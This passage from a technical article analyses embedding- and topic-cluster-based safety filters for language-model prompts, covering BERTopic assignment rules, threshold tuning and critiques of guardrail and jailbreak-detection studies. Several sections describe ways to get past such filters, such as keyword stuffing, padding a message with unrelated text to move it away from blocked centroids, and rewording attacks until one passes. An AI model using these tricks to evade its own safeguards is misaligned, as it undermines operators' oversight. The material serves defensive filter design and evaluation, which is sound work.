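A large cluster is more likely to mix permitted and forbidden texts. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) combined prompts from five public safety test sets and used k-means to sort them into six clusters. One standard test for choosing the number of clusters gave five and another gave six. Their minimum sample was 8,175 prompts, or an average of more than 1,300 per cluster.

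GPT-4 named each cluster from four of its prompts and a list of harm categories, which included "Other" for anything that did not fit. It never chose "Other". This may be reasonable for a collection of safety tests, but in ordinary traffic a model choosing from a list of harms might label a harmless cluster as harmful. The labels were consistent when the request was repeated, but they can be wrong every time because each request used the same four prompts.

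Bennion and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about individual prompts from the cluster they belong to. Blocking a whole cluster does exactly that.

Large clusters can also hide whole subjects. For Bluesky's "porn" label, the best-scoring settings required at least 4,815 posts per cluster in a sample of 300,000. A subject that made up 1% of the sample, or 3,000 posts, could not have had its own cluster.

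Smaller clusters take more work to review because there are more of them. Labelling 40 texts per topic would mean reading 1,520 texts for the 38 topics in the red-team study, and 18,440 for the 461 topics that Doan and colleagues found in their support-group posts. Each reviewer also faces more borderline decisions, and two reviewers may treat near-identical clusters differently.

A sensible compromise is to start with moderately large clusters and split only the mixed ones, by clustering their texts again with a lower minimum cluster size. This works when the forbidden texts concern a distinct part of the subject. If they discuss the same thing as the permitted texts in similar words, the smaller clusters will be mixed too.

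### Merging topics

The operator can set a target number of topics with `nr_topics` or choose topics to merge by hand with `merge_topics`. According to BERTopic's documentation, setting a target number merges topics even if they aren't very similar, so it is better to adjust the clustering first. Setting `nr_topics` to "auto" is safer because the library then runs HDBSCAN on the topics and merges only those that have a close match.

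Language models can also choose which topics to merge. In the method that Janssens and colleagues tested, the model picks the two topics that overlap most, the software merges them and updates the descriptions, and the process repeats until the target number of topics is reached. Compared with simply raising the minimum cluster size, the language models produced more varied keywords on all three collections of tweets, but every model produced less coherent keywords on the cyberbullying tweets. Coherence is weak evidence about filtering, as the newsgroup and news results showed, but this test gives no reason to think that a language model can be left to merge abusive topics unsupervised.

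A filter doesn't need merged topics. The operator can block five clusters about weapons and leave them separate, which makes it easy to unblock one later. Merging mainly shortens the list of names. It is fairly safe once reviewers have sampled the clusters and reached the same decision on each, but risky before then, because two topics can share most of their keywords and have very different violation rates. BERTopic numbers its topics by size, so a merge can change the numbers. An operator who stores the blocklist as topic numbers should check it after every merge.

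### Seeding topics

An operator may want to block a subject that has no cluster of its own. BERTopic's *Guided Topic Modeling* describes how to supply lists of seed words for such subjects, such as "bomb, detonator, fuse". BERTopic embeds each list and compares every text with the lists and with the average embedding of the whole corpus. A text closest to one of the lists gets a provisional label, and UMAP uses those labels to move similar texts closer together. These seed words can therefore affect which cluster a text joins, unlike the seed words that only change keyword weights.

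Seeding has only a slight effect, so the seeded topic will not appear if the corpus contains too few texts on the subject or if those texts split into several smaller topics. Guided modelling also raises the seed words' keyword weights. If an operator seeds "bomb" and then finds a topic with "bomb" among its keywords, they should read the texts before concluding that the seeding worked.

Zero-shot topic modelling lets the operator name topics before any clustering. BERTopic assigns each text to the most similar name if their cosine similarity is high enough, then clusters the remaining texts as usual. Grootendorst describes the matching step as essentially a semantic search. Because this step involves no clustering, a subject with only 20 texts can still get its own topic.

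Which texts a zero-shot topic takes in depends heavily on the minimum similarity. BERTopic sets it at 0.7 by default, while Grootendorst uses 0.85 in an example with a different encoder. The two sentences about good weather in the Sentence Transformers manual scored 0.67, so even that pair would fall short of the default. The forbidden topic may be almost empty if the minimum is too high, and will include permitted texts on the same subject if it is too low. A zero-shot topic needs the same checks as any other cluster, even though the operator chose its name.

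### Estimating violation rates

Before blocking anything, the operator should estimate what share of each cluster's texts are violations:

1. Draw a random sample from every cluster, including those with harmless names, and from the outlier group.
2. Have two people label each text against the written policy without seeing the cluster's name, and have a third person settle disagreements.
3. Divide the number of violations by the sample size to get the violation rate. Multiply the rate by the cluster's size to estimate how many violations it holds.
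4. Label more texts where the decision is close, then block the cluster, allow it or split it.

The sample used to estimate rates has to be random. BERTopic's representative texts are useful for naming clusters but not for estimating rates, because the library selects them for being typical. The Bluesky naming samples have a similar bias, because posts that HDBSCAN assigned to a cluster with higher confidence were more likely to be selected.

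Reviewers need to sample the outlier group because it may contain many violations. BERTopic's advice that outliers "should typically be ignored" is reasonable for exploring the subjects in a corpus but bad for building a filter.

Having two labellers and a tiebreaker is practical. Singh and colleagues did this for their safety judgements, and the first two annotators agreed on 1,827 of 2,000 posts. Labellers should also see the earlier messages in a conversation. The annotators agreed with 90.9% of Bluesky's flags on original posts but only 71.5% of its flags on replies, which they read without the thread.

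Small samples give rough estimates. If 6 of 40 sampled texts from a cluster are violations, the estimated rate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 7% and 29%. That range may be enough to rule out blocking the cluster, or more labelling may be needed, depending on how harmful it is to block acceptable texts and to miss violations.

### An illustrative example

In a hypothetical example, an operator has 20,000 prompts, of which 600 are violations. Reviewers have labelled every prompt, so there is no sampling error.

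| Group | Prompts | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A (weapon building) | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| Cluster B (hacking) | 800 | 120 | 15% |
| Cluster C (medicines) | 1,200 | 60 | 5% |
| All other clusters | 12,700 | 90 | 0.7% |
| Outlier group | 5,000 | 120 | 2.4% |

All three named clusters sound like things a cautious operator would block. Blocking them gives these results:

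| Blocked clusters | Violations blocked | Permitted prompts blocked | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 210 | 90 | 35% | 70% | 0.5% |
| A and B | 330 | 770 | 55% | 30% | 4.0% |
| A, B and C | 390 | 1,910 | 65% | 17% | 9.8% |

Adding cluster C blocks 60 more violations and 1,140 more permitted prompts. Even then, 210 violations get through.

The best option depends on how much worse it is to miss a violation than to block a permitted prompt. If a miss is *w* times as bad, an option's total penalty is the number of permitted prompts blocked plus *w* times the number of violations missed. The lowest penalty in each row is in bold.

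| Cost of a missed violation | Block A | Block A and B | Block A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | **1,260** | 1,580 | 2,540 |
| 10 | 3,990 | **3,470** | 4,010 |
| 30 | 11,790 | 8,870 | **8,210** |

The operator can also decide on each cluster separately. If *p* is the cluster's violation rate, blocking is worthwhile when:

cost of a missed violation / cost of a wrongly blocked prompt > (1 - *p*) / *p*

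The right-hand side is the number of permitted prompts per violation in the cluster, which is about 0.4 for A, 5.7 for B and 19 for C. An operator who considers a missed violation ten times as bad as a wrongly blocked prompt should therefore block A and B but not C. The ratio for the outlier group is about 41, so blocking it makes sense only if the operator considers a missed violation more than about 41 times as bad as a wrongly blocked prompt.

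How serious an error is can differ between clusters. Missing a request for help building a bomb may be far worse than missing a request for sleeping pills without a prescription, and wrongly refusing a patient's question about a medicine may be worse than refusing a hobbyist's question about knives. If so, the operator should apply the rule to each cluster separately and weigh the errors for that cluster. Some operators also have a fixed limit on the false-positive rate. If that limit is 1%, blocking A is the only one of the three options that meets it.

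A careless merge can lead to a worse blocking decision. With the same figures, merging A and B would create a cluster of 1,100 prompts with a violation rate of 30%, or 2.3 permitted prompts per violation. At a penalty of 3 per missed violation, the rule would favour blocking the merged cluster, for a total penalty of 1,580. Keeping the clusters separate and blocking only A would give a total penalty of 1,260.

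Splitting can have the opposite effect. Suppose reclustering B separates 150 prompts about breaking into other people's accounts, 90 of them violations, from 650 prompts about computer security in general. Blocking A and the account prompts would give a recall of 50%, a precision of 67% and a false-positive rate of 0.8%. The filter would miss 30 more violations than if it blocked A and all of B, but it would block 620 fewer permitted prompts.

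These calculations assume that the prompts resemble live traffic. If the operator had added known attacks to the corpus to help forbidden clusters form, the violation rates would be too high. For example, if 150 of the 210 violations in A came from an attack collection, the remaining 150 prompts would include only 60 violations, a rate of 40% instead of 70%. The added attacks can stay in the corpus for clustering, but the operator should exclude them when estimating the rates.

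## Assigning a new text to a cluster

After the operator chooses which clusters to block, the filter must decide which cluster, if any, each new message belongs to. BERTopic has two rules for this, and applies one or the other depending on how the operator built and saved the model. The operator can also bypass BERTopic's assignment and compare the message's embedding directly with the blocked centroids or with stored examples of violations. The same message can pass under one of these methods and be blocked under another.

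### HDBSCAN's approximate prediction

A newly fitted BERTopic model normally assigns new text using HDBSCAN, the algorithm that formed its clusters. Adding each new message to the corpus and clustering again could create, split or merge clusters, so the topics on the blocklist would keep changing. *Predicting clusters for new points*, a tutorial for the hdbscan Python library, describes a shortcut that keeps the clusters fixed and works out where the new text would fall among them.

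BERTopic embeds the text, and UMAP gives it a position in the same five-dimensional space as the corpus. The source code of hdbscan then works as follows:

1. It finds the corpus texts nearest to the new text *x*, twice as many as the `min_samples` setting.
2. For each neighbour *y*, it calculates the same adjusted distance that HDBSCAN used to form the clusters: *d*(*x*,*y*) = max(core(*x*), core(*y*), |*x* - *y*|). Here core(*x*) and core(*y*) are the core distances of the two texts.
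3. It picks the neighbour with the smallest *d*.
4. It assigns the new text to that neighbour's cluster if *d* is smaller than the distance at which the cluster split off from the rest of the corpus. Otherwise the text goes into the outlier group (-1).

Each cluster therefore has its own cut-off, which comes from the data. If a cluster about bombs split off at a distance of 0.5, a new text at 0.3 joins it and a text at 0.6 becomes an outlier. A text also becomes an outlier if its chosen neighbour is one, however similar the two are. As a result, somebody who repeats an attack from the outlier group would probably get past a filter that blocks every numbered topic.

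The library also returns a membership strength between 0 and 1. It divides 1/*d* by the highest value of 1/*d* in the cluster and caps the result at 1. If the highest value is 10, a text at a distance *d* of 0.4 has a strength of 2.5/10, or 0.25. The strength measures how deep in the cluster the text lies, not the probability that it breaks the policy.

In the tutorial's example, 35 of 50 random points scattered over a small two-dimensional dataset get the outlier label, -1. Real messages aren't random points, so this result can't be used to estimate the outlier rate in live traffic, but it shows that the rule readily leaves points unassigned. A topic filter allows texts labeled -1 unless the operator has also blocked the outlier group.

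### The nearest centroid

The other rule in BERTopic compares the text's embedding with the centroid *μ* of every topic and picks the most similar:

topic(*x*) = the topic *c* with the highest cos(*x*, *μ*<sub>*c*</sub>)

This rule assigns every text to a topic, even when the best match is poor. A question about pancakes might have a similarity of only 0.1 to the closest topic and still be assigned to it.

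A centroid also represents some clusters badly. HDBSCAN can find long or curved clusters, and the centroid of such a cluster may lie where the cluster has few or no texts. Texts at the ends of the cluster may be closer to a neighbouring cluster's centroid than to their own. If the cluster is blocked and its neighbour is permitted, the filter allows messages that HDBSCAN would have put in the blocked cluster.

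### What changes when the model is saved

BERTopic's guide to saving models recommends the safetensors format, which is small and relatively safe to load. Models saved this way, or in the similar PyTorch format, don't include UMAP or HDBSCAN, so after reloading they assign texts by nearest centroid. Only the pickle format keeps the whole model, but pickle files can run arbitrary code when loaded and typically work only in an identical software environment.

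| | Pickle | Safetensors or PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Often over 500 MB | Can be under 20 MB |
| Usual rule for new texts | HDBSCAN's approximate prediction | Nearest centroid |
| Where the comparison happens | Reduced space, five dimensions by default | Full embedding |
| Meaning of -1 | The text falls outside every cluster | The outlier group has the nearest centroid |
| Score returned by default | Membership strength | Highest cosine similarity |

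An operator who tests a newly fitted model, saves it as recommended and deploys the reloaded copy is therefore using a different decision rule from the one they tested. The score also changes from membership strength to cosine similarity, so a cut-off of 0.6 no longer means the same thing.

BERTopic's source code averages the outliers' embeddings as if they were a topic, and a reloaded model returns -1, the outlier label, when that average is the closest match. Since outliers can be about anything, their average is a vague mixture of subjects, so a message unlike anything in the corpus may still be slightly closer to a real topic. If the fitted model had no outliers, the reloaded model can't return -1.

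Zero-shot topics, which the operator names before clustering, cause the same switch even if the model is never saved. If at least one corpus text matches a zero-shot topic, BERTopic discards the HDBSCAN model and assigns new texts to the nearest centroid. The minimum similarity for zero-shot topics applies only during fitting, so a new message can be assigned to one with a much lower similarity.

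Merging topics also affects the two rules differently. HDBSCAN still assigns a text to one of the original clusters, and BERTopic then looks up the merged topic's number. The nearest-centroid rule uses a new centroid, the average of the old ones weighted by size. If the operator merges a forbidden topic of 100 texts with a permitted topic of 900, the permitted texts carry nine-tenths of the weight in the new centroid, and forbidden messages may then be closer to some other topic.

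Changing a topic's keywords can affect the nearest-centroid rule. According to BERTopic's *Releases*, `update_topics` and `partial_fit` build topic embeddings from weighted keywords instead of averaging the texts. It also lists a fix in version 0.16.1 for a bug that put the outlier group in the wrong position in models with zero-shot topics, which caused prediction problems. The nearest-centroid code determines topic numbers by position, so a bug like this could make a filter block the wrong topic.

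The simplest safeguard is to run the same few thousand messages through the model before saving it and after reloading it, then check every message whose decision changes. The operator should measure recall and precision on the reloaded copy, because that is the one that will be deployed.

### A minimum similarity to a blocked centroid

A filter doesn't have to find the best topic for a message. It can block any message that is similar enough to a blocked centroid, even if a permitted centroid is closer:

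block *x* if cos(*x*, *μ*<sub>*b*</sub>) ≥ *t* for any blocked topic *b*

Here *t* is the threshold. The difference from the nearest-centroid rule is clearest with a message about two subjects. Suppose somebody writes mostly about cleaning a hunting rifle, which is permitted, but ends by asking how to make it fire automatically, which isn't. Let *b* be the centroid of the blocked topic and *p* the centroid of the permitted one, both scaled to length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to each other. Suppose the message's embedding is *x* = 0.4*b* + 0.6*p*. Then:

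- *x* · *b* = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52
- *x* · *p* = 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.68
- |*x*| = √(0.4² + 0.6² + 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2) = √0.616 ≈ 0.785
- cos(*x*, *b*) = 0.52/0.785 ≈ 0.66
- cos(*x*, *p*) = 0.68/0.785 ≈ 0.87

The nearest-centroid rule allows the message because its similarity to the allowed centroid (0.87) is higher than its similarity to the blocked one (0.66). A rule that blocks any message with a similarity of at least 0.6 to the blocked centroid would block it. For mixtures of these two centroids, the nearest-centroid rule blocks only when *b* has more than half the weight, while the 0.6 threshold blocks once *b* has about 35%. A threshold of 0.77 would give the same decisions as the nearest-centroid rule for these mixtures.

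Real embeddings don't mix this neatly, and most messages also contain material unrelated to either topic. Suppose the rifle message includes a long story about a family holiday, which adds a component at right angles to both centroids and as long as *x*. Both similarities fall by a factor of √2, to about 0.47 for the blocked topic and 0.61 for the permitted one. The permitted topic is still closer, but the similarity to the blocked topic no longer reaches the 0.6 threshold. Splitting long messages, both when fitting the model and when screening, would help.

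Another way to handle mixed texts is to give each text a degree of membership in every topic. *A Categorical Description of Hierarchical Topic Modelling* (Ruscitti, 2026) uses membership values between 0 and 1, so a book like *Gödel, Escher, Bach* can belong to both art and mathematics. The same idea applies to filtering, although the paper presents a mathematical framework for searching collections and does not test filtering.

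Setting `calculate_probabilities=True` in BERTopic returns a score for every topic. With HDBSCAN, these scores are approximate membership probabilities. If a message scores 0.40 for a permitted topic and 0.30 and 0.25 for two blocked ones, the permitted topic ranks first, but a filter could still block the message because the blocked topics total 0.55. In a model that uses nearest centroids, the scores are cosine similarities. The operator can compare each one with a threshold but shouldn't add them up. With the setting off, this kind of model returns only the highest similarity, which may belong to a permitted topic.

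### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold blocks more violations and more permitted texts. The operator needs labelled messages to find the right balance, preferably ones that played no part in fitting the model. For each message, the operator records the highest similarity to any blocked centroid, then counts what different thresholds would block. A hypothetical set of 1,000 messages, 50 of them violations, might give these results:

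| Threshold | Violations blocked | Permitted messages blocked | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 | 190 | 90% | 19% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 35 | 57 | 70% | 38% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 20 | 9 | 40% | 69% | 0.9% |

The penalty from the previous section also applies here. If missing a violation is three times as bad as blocking a permitted message, 0.7 has the lowest total penalty of the three (99). If it is ten times as bad, 0.6 has the lowest (207), and if it is thirty times as bad, 0.5 does (340).

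Choosing the threshold with the highest accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is usually a mistake for a filter, because accuracy counts both kinds of error equally and depends heavily on how common violations are. In the example, accuracy is highest at 0.7, where the filter makes 39 errors. But if only 10 of the messages were violations and the filter still caught 40% of them, it would make 15 errors at that threshold, while blocking nothing would result in only 10.

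One threshold may not suit every blocked topic, because some clusters are tighter than others. If the embeddings have length 1 and the average cosine similarity between pairs of texts in a large cluster is *r*, the average similarity between a text and the centroid is about √*r*. This average is about 0.77 for a tight cluster with *r* = 0.6 and 0.55 for a loose one with *r* = 0.3. A threshold of 0.65 would probably block most texts like those in the tight cluster and miss most texts like those in the loose one.

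The same formula explains why a similarity threshold set for comparing texts with centroids doesn't suit comparisons with individual examples. A typical text in the tight cluster has a similarity of 0.77 to the centroid but only 0.6 to another text chosen at random from that cluster. Thresholds also don't transfer between encoders, because each encoder distributes similarity scores differently.

### A centroid rule for export-control questions

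In *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi tested a threshold on a single centroid, though without BERTopic. They wanted to protect a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export controls, the laws on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. They mainly worried that people would use an expensive language model for free by asking the chatbot about other things.

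The centroid was the average embedding of 86 on-topic questions written by an expert, such as "Where are laser oscillators regulated?" The filter refused any question whose similarity to the centroid fell below a threshold, so it admitted a permitted topic instead of blocking a forbidden one. To set the threshold, the researchers added 86 off-topic questions and chose the value that gave the highest accuracy on all 172.

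They compared this rule with a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns a boundary between two labelled groups, trained on the same 172 questions. Both methods then faced off-topic questions with one to five random export-control terms added at the front, a trick known as keyword stuffing. The larger of the two test sets had 336 questions, and this is the share each method refused:

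| Encoder | Centroid, 1 term | Centroid, 5 terms | SVM, 1 term | SVM, 5 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE Multilingual Gemma 2 | 98.5% | 100% | 98.2% | 51.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 71.4% | 28.6% | 97.0% | 70.2% |
| Multilingual E5 Large Instruct | 55.1% | 8.9% | 98.2% | 68.5% |
| Japanese BERT | 71.4% | 58.3% | 96.4% | 64.3% |
| Japanese-English Sentence-BERT | 78.0% | 19.6% | 89.3% | 56.5% |

Rzepka and colleagues' conclusion that the centroid rule resists keyword stuffing better than the SVM holds only for the Gemma encoder. With the other four encoders, the SVM refused more of the keyword-stuffed questions, however many terms were added. A better reading is that the centroid rule's performance depends very heavily on the encoder, ranging from nearly perfect with one to almost useless with another.

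Even the nearly perfect result is hard to interpret, because the study doesn't report how many on-topic questions the filter wrongly refused. A filter that refused everything would score 100%. The researchers used all 86 on-topic questions to build the centroid and set the threshold, so they had none left for a fair test of wrongful refusals. They suggest that extra terms, even ones from the same field, pull a question away from the tight centre of the export-control questions. This may be right, but a very strict threshold would also produce high refusal rates.

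The same problem affects their test on 34 off-topic questions translated into English. The centroid rule refused all of them with three encoders, and 79% and 82% with the other two. One of those three encoders was made only for Japanese. It may place all English text far from the Japanese centroid, so it might also refuse an English question about laser exports.

If the researchers' explanation for the Gemma result is correct, someone could evade a filter that blocks topics by adding enough other text to move a message away from the blocked centroids. The added text wouldn't have to imitate any particular permitted subject. In a filter that accepts only permitted topics, moving a message away from their centroids would instead get it refused.

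### The nearest stored examples

A filter can also do without clusters and compare a message with individual violations. In a common version, the operator stores the embeddings of known violations, finds the *k* closest to the new text and averages their cosine distances, where cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity:

*D*(*x*) = the average of 1 - cos(*x*, *e*<sub>*i*</sub>) over the *k* nearest stored examples *e*<sub>*i*</sub>

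The filter blocks the text if *D*(*x*) is below a threshold. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, used this rule, also without BERTopic, to separate safe Arabic prompts from unsafe ones in a competition. They stored only unsafe examples, set *k* to 5 and classed a prompt as unsafe if its average distance was below 0.45 (an average similarity above 0.55).

AlDahoul and Zaki first used a logistic regression classifier on OpenAI embeddings. It had a macro F1 of 0.93 on 2,405 development prompts, about 80% of them unsafe. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The classifier did much worse in the final test, where half of the prompts were safe. They switched to the nearest-example rule, which scored 0.845.

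They blame the drop on the changed balance between safe and unsafe prompts, but their figures suggest that this explains only a small part of it. In development, the classifier correctly identified 88% of safe prompts and 97% of unsafe ones. If those rates had held, its macro F1 on a balanced set would still have been about 0.925. The test prompts must have been harder in some other way, perhaps because the safe ones differed from those in the training data. An operator who moves a filter from a collection of attacks to ordinary traffic faces the same two changes, in how common violations are and in what permitted messages look like.

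The 0.845 may also be slightly too high, since the researchers adopted the rule after seeing the classifier's results on the test set. As with the balanced test by Chua and colleagues, precision would be much lower in ordinary traffic. If one message in a hundred were a violation, precision would be only about 5%, assuming an error rate of about 15% on both safe and unsafe prompts, which is roughly in line with the overall accuracy of 0.847.

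### Topic membership or nearest examples

HDBSCAN's approximate prediction is a nearest-neighbour search that finds a similar text in the corpus and gives the new message that text's cluster. The filter then blocks or allows the message based on the cluster's status, regardless of whether the neighbour itself broke the policy. In the hypothetical weapon-building cluster with a 70% violation rate, the filter blocks a new message even if its closest match is a permitted question about antique muskets. A filter that stored labelled examples of both permitted texts and violations could allow it.

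Storing examples also helps with rare violations. A subject with eight known violations is too small for its own cluster under BERTopic's default minimum of 10, but all eight can be stored as examples. The filter can use a new example as soon as the operator adds it, without refitting the model or reviewing the clusters again.

Averaging over several neighbours can cancel this advantage. Suppose the store contains only one request about nerve agents, and a new message is almost the same, at a distance of 0.1. If the next four examples concern other subjects and lie at 0.7, the average distance is 0.58, and a filter with a threshold of 0.45 lets the message through. With *k* = 1, the filter would block it, but a single mislabelled example could then block every message that resembles it. It is safer to keep averaging and store at least *k* varied examples of each serious violation.

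Screening by topic membership needs far less labelling than an example store, because an operator can review 38 topics by sampling each one but must decide on every text that goes into the store. A topic can also cover messages that fit the general subject but aren't close to any known violation. This breadth suits a bank's policy against any discussion of cryptocurrency, but not a policy that forbids only certain requests about medicines.

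Speed is rarely a reason to compare a new text with topics rather than with individual stored embeddings. Rzepka and colleagues note that libraries such as FAISS can search thousands of stored embeddings in less than a millisecond. Computing the new text's embedding can take longer, but both approaches require it. In their tests on a laptop, the Gemma encoder usually took about ten times as long as Sentence-BERT.

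Stored examples make individual decisions easier to explain, because the operator can see which known violations the message resembled. A topic number is less informative, but with the full HDBSCAN model, the operator can call hdbscan's prediction function directly with `return_connecting_points=True` to find the corpus text that determined the assignment. If a patient's question about painkillers was blocked because its closest match was another patient's question, the operator knows that the cluster needs splitting.

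## Violations that match no blocked cluster

A topic filter can assign every message to the right cluster and still miss many violations, because some belong to clusters that the operator has allowed and others belong to no cluster at all. For a filter that blocks whole clusters, recall therefore has a ceiling:

recall ≤ violations in blocked clusters / all violations

In the example with 20,000 prompts, the clusters about weapon building, hacking and medicines contain 390 of the 600 violations, so blocking all three gives a recall of at most 65%. Assignment errors lower it further. If the filter assigned a tenth of those 390 violations to permitted clusters, recall would be 58.5%.

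Of the other 210 violations, 90 are scattered through the ordinary clusters, where the operator would have to block about 140 permitted prompts for each violation stopped. The remaining 120 are in the outlier group. Blocking that group too would raise recall to 85%, but it would block another 4,880 permitted prompts, raising the false-positive rate from 9.8% to 35% and lowering precision to 7%.

A filter that blocks any message similar enough to a blocked centroid can catch messages outside the blocked clusters. With a low similarity threshold, it might catch a request for a forged prescription that BERTopic had put in a cluster about office paperwork. It would not catch a fake rental listing unless the threshold was low enough to also block a lot of unrelated text.

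Violations make up only 0.7% of the prompts in the ordinary clusters, so a random sample of 40 prompts from a typical one would contain none about 75% of the time. An operator who reviews one cluster at a time may conclude that they are all free of violations. Sampling from all the ordinary clusters together works better, since 1,000 random prompts would contain about seven violations.

No one seems to have published a breakdown of why violations end up outside blocked clusters. The causes below follow mostly from how the method works. Existing studies test parts of this argument, but on language models or other kinds of filters.

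### Rare subjects

A larger corpus can help rare violations reach the minimum cluster size, but it may have to be very large. Suppose one message in 20,000 asks how to forge a residence permit, and the minimum is the default of 10. A corpus of 200,000 messages would contain ten such requests on average, but the chance of it containing at least ten is only 54%. With 300,000 messages, the chance rises to 93%. If the minimum were 100, it would take about two million messages to get that many requests on average. Even then, the requests have to be similar enough to form a crowded region.

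Some kinds of violation are too rare to form a cluster, even in a collection made up mostly of violations. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) built a content moderation benchmark, one part of which has 2,000 texts, 70% of them unsafe. They labelled each violation with an action and a target, such as "insult" and "gender". General insults appear 591 times, but hate about disability appears only seven times, hate about physical appearance three times, and hate about socioeconomic class once. None of these three kinds of hate could form its own cluster at BERTopic's default minimum cluster size, and they would be even rarer in ordinary traffic.

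Violations can still miss the blocked clusters when every text is forced into a cluster. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) audited a public Anthropic dataset that developers use to train models to be helpful and harmless. The audit used k-means to sort the dataset's red-team prompts into ten clusters. Questions about embezzling money, getting an unmarked gun and making a fake vaccine card all went into one cluster, labeled "Other Illegal Activities". An operator could block that cluster because nearly everything in it is an attempted attack. In ordinary traffic, the same questions would probably be grouped with permitted ones about accounting, hunting and vaccination.

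### New subjects

If nobody had asked about a subject when the operator collected the corpus, the model has no cluster for it. The model labels a new message about that subject as an outlier or assigns it to the most similar existing cluster.

The closest available test of this uses stored examples instead of clusters. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, stored the embeddings of 13,811 English attack prompts, a collection they call a codebook. Their filter blocks a message if its cosine similarity to the closest entry reaches a threshold. They tried it on four datasets, in English and in machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. This is the recall they report with the false-positive rate held to about 1%:

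| Test set | English | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the codebook's own source | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| Attacks that follow common templates | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench (varied harmful requests) | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 (a broad range of unsafe content) | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

Translation made much less difference than the kind of attack did. The English codebook caught most of the template-like attacks in all four languages, but it missed nearly all the unsafe prompts in Aegis, even in English. With the threshold loosened to balance missed violations against false alarms, it still caught only half of the unsafe English prompts in Aegis and wrongly blocked 29% of the safe ones.

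Alanova and colleagues conclude that the method works on standard attack templates and fails on more varied content. The first row of the table doesn't fit this explanation very well. The test prompts in that row came from the same collection as the codebook, yet recall was only 26%. A looser threshold raised recall to 78% but also raised the false-positive rate to 28%, so many safe prompts in that collection must also resemble the stored attacks. Unfamiliar subjects are therefore only part of the reason for the low recall.

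Adding examples catches more violations but also blocks more harmless messages. The filter uses the highest similarity to any entry, so at a fixed threshold adding an entry can block more messages but never fewer. Using the full codebook instead of a quarter of it raised recall on the Russian prompts translated by an open-source model from 65% to 82%, and raised the false-positive rate from 23% to 44%. On the English prompts, recall rose by only 3 percentage points, to 98%, while the false-positive rate rose by 17 points, to 80%.

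The researchers also put the filter in front of three language models and counted successful attacks, which fell by an average of 96% on the first dataset and 19% on Aegis. The 96% is less impressive than it looks because the filter must have been running at a much looser threshold, with many more false alarms. In one of the Russian tests, the published counts imply that only about eight of 500 unsafe prompts got past the filter, which is impossible at a recall of around 22%.

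A cluster covers a wider range of text than a single stored prompt, so a BERTopic filter might catch more new variations on a known subject than a filter that compares inputs with stored prompts, but it has no such advantage when the subject has no cluster.

Some people also reword requests to get past the filter, and anyone who can see which messages are blocked can keep trying until a version gets through. The filter's recall will therefore tend to be lower against these people than on old attacks.

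### Violations that can occur under any subject

Rules against deception, harassment and the disclosure of private data forbid a way of acting, whatever the subject. A fake invoice for roof repairs is about roofing, and a post that reveals a neighbour's address may be about parking. BERTopic would probably group each with permitted texts on the same subject, and an operator can hardly block every message about roofing.

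Such violations sometimes form clusters when people phrase them similarly. In the red-team study, requests for home addresses and phone numbers had their own topic. But a post that discloses somebody's address may look nothing like a request for one.

Dong and colleagues label the action (insult, prejudice, hate, discrimination or immoral behaviour) separately from the target (religion, gender, profession and so on). A cluster can capture the target, because texts about religion, for example, share vocabulary, but the policy also depends on the action. The most common action-target pair in their data, the general insult, has no particular target for a cluster to form around.

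Their benchmark also applies different rules to the same texts. The rules for shopping reviews forbid all insults, while those for live chat at video game tournaments forbid insults about gender but allow most others. The clusters would be identical on both platforms, so an operator could adapt a topic filter to the chat only if insults about gender happened to have their own clusters.

Language models had trouble with this too. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the shopping rules but 0.51 under the chat rules. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones may do better. Unlike a BERTopic cluster, a language model can at least take the rule as input.

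Chehbouni and colleagues sorted red-team prompts into ten clusters and labeled one "Irrelevant" because many of its prompts were not real attacks. The cluster includes a question about the noises dinosaurs made, but also a joke that mimics a Hispanic accent. Whether the joke breaks the rules depends on the policy, but an operator who trusted the label would never see it.

Written policies for AI systems contain many rules about manner. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) extracted 405 rules from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and sorted them by topic. They used a language model with a yes-or-no test for each topic, not embeddings or BERTopic. Because of this method, and because they sorted rules rather than user messages, an operator can't use the results to predict how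 user messages would cluster.

To describe what the 405 rules cover, the researchers settled on 20 topics, all of them kinds of behaviour, such as choosing a tone, signalling uncertainty and resisting pressure to flatter the user. They then divided the seven largest into narrower ones, for a total of 45. Of the 405 rules, 162 (40%) belonged to more than one of the 45 topics, and 21 clearly fitted none. Most of those 21 concern how to resolve conflicts between instructions, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the topic list, so the number is weak evidence that some rules cannot be classified.

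Rules like these apply to a model's replies, so they matter mainly to an operator who screens output. A topic filter could pick out replies about parenting, but it couldn't separate out the ones that flatter the parent.

### Several violations in one text

Another part of the benchmark by Dong and colleagues tests whether language models detect every rule a text breaks. Of its 1,400 texts, 980 are unsafe, and 81% of those break two or more rules. This rate is artificial because the researchers had a language model merge simpler texts to create such cases.

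The evaluation covered more than 20 language models current in 2025, but no topic filters. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a micro-F1 of 0.79, a score that pools all the labels and so depends mostly on common violations such as insults. Its macro-F1, which gives every category equal weight, was only 0.54, because the model was much worse at the rarer categories, such as drug abuse.

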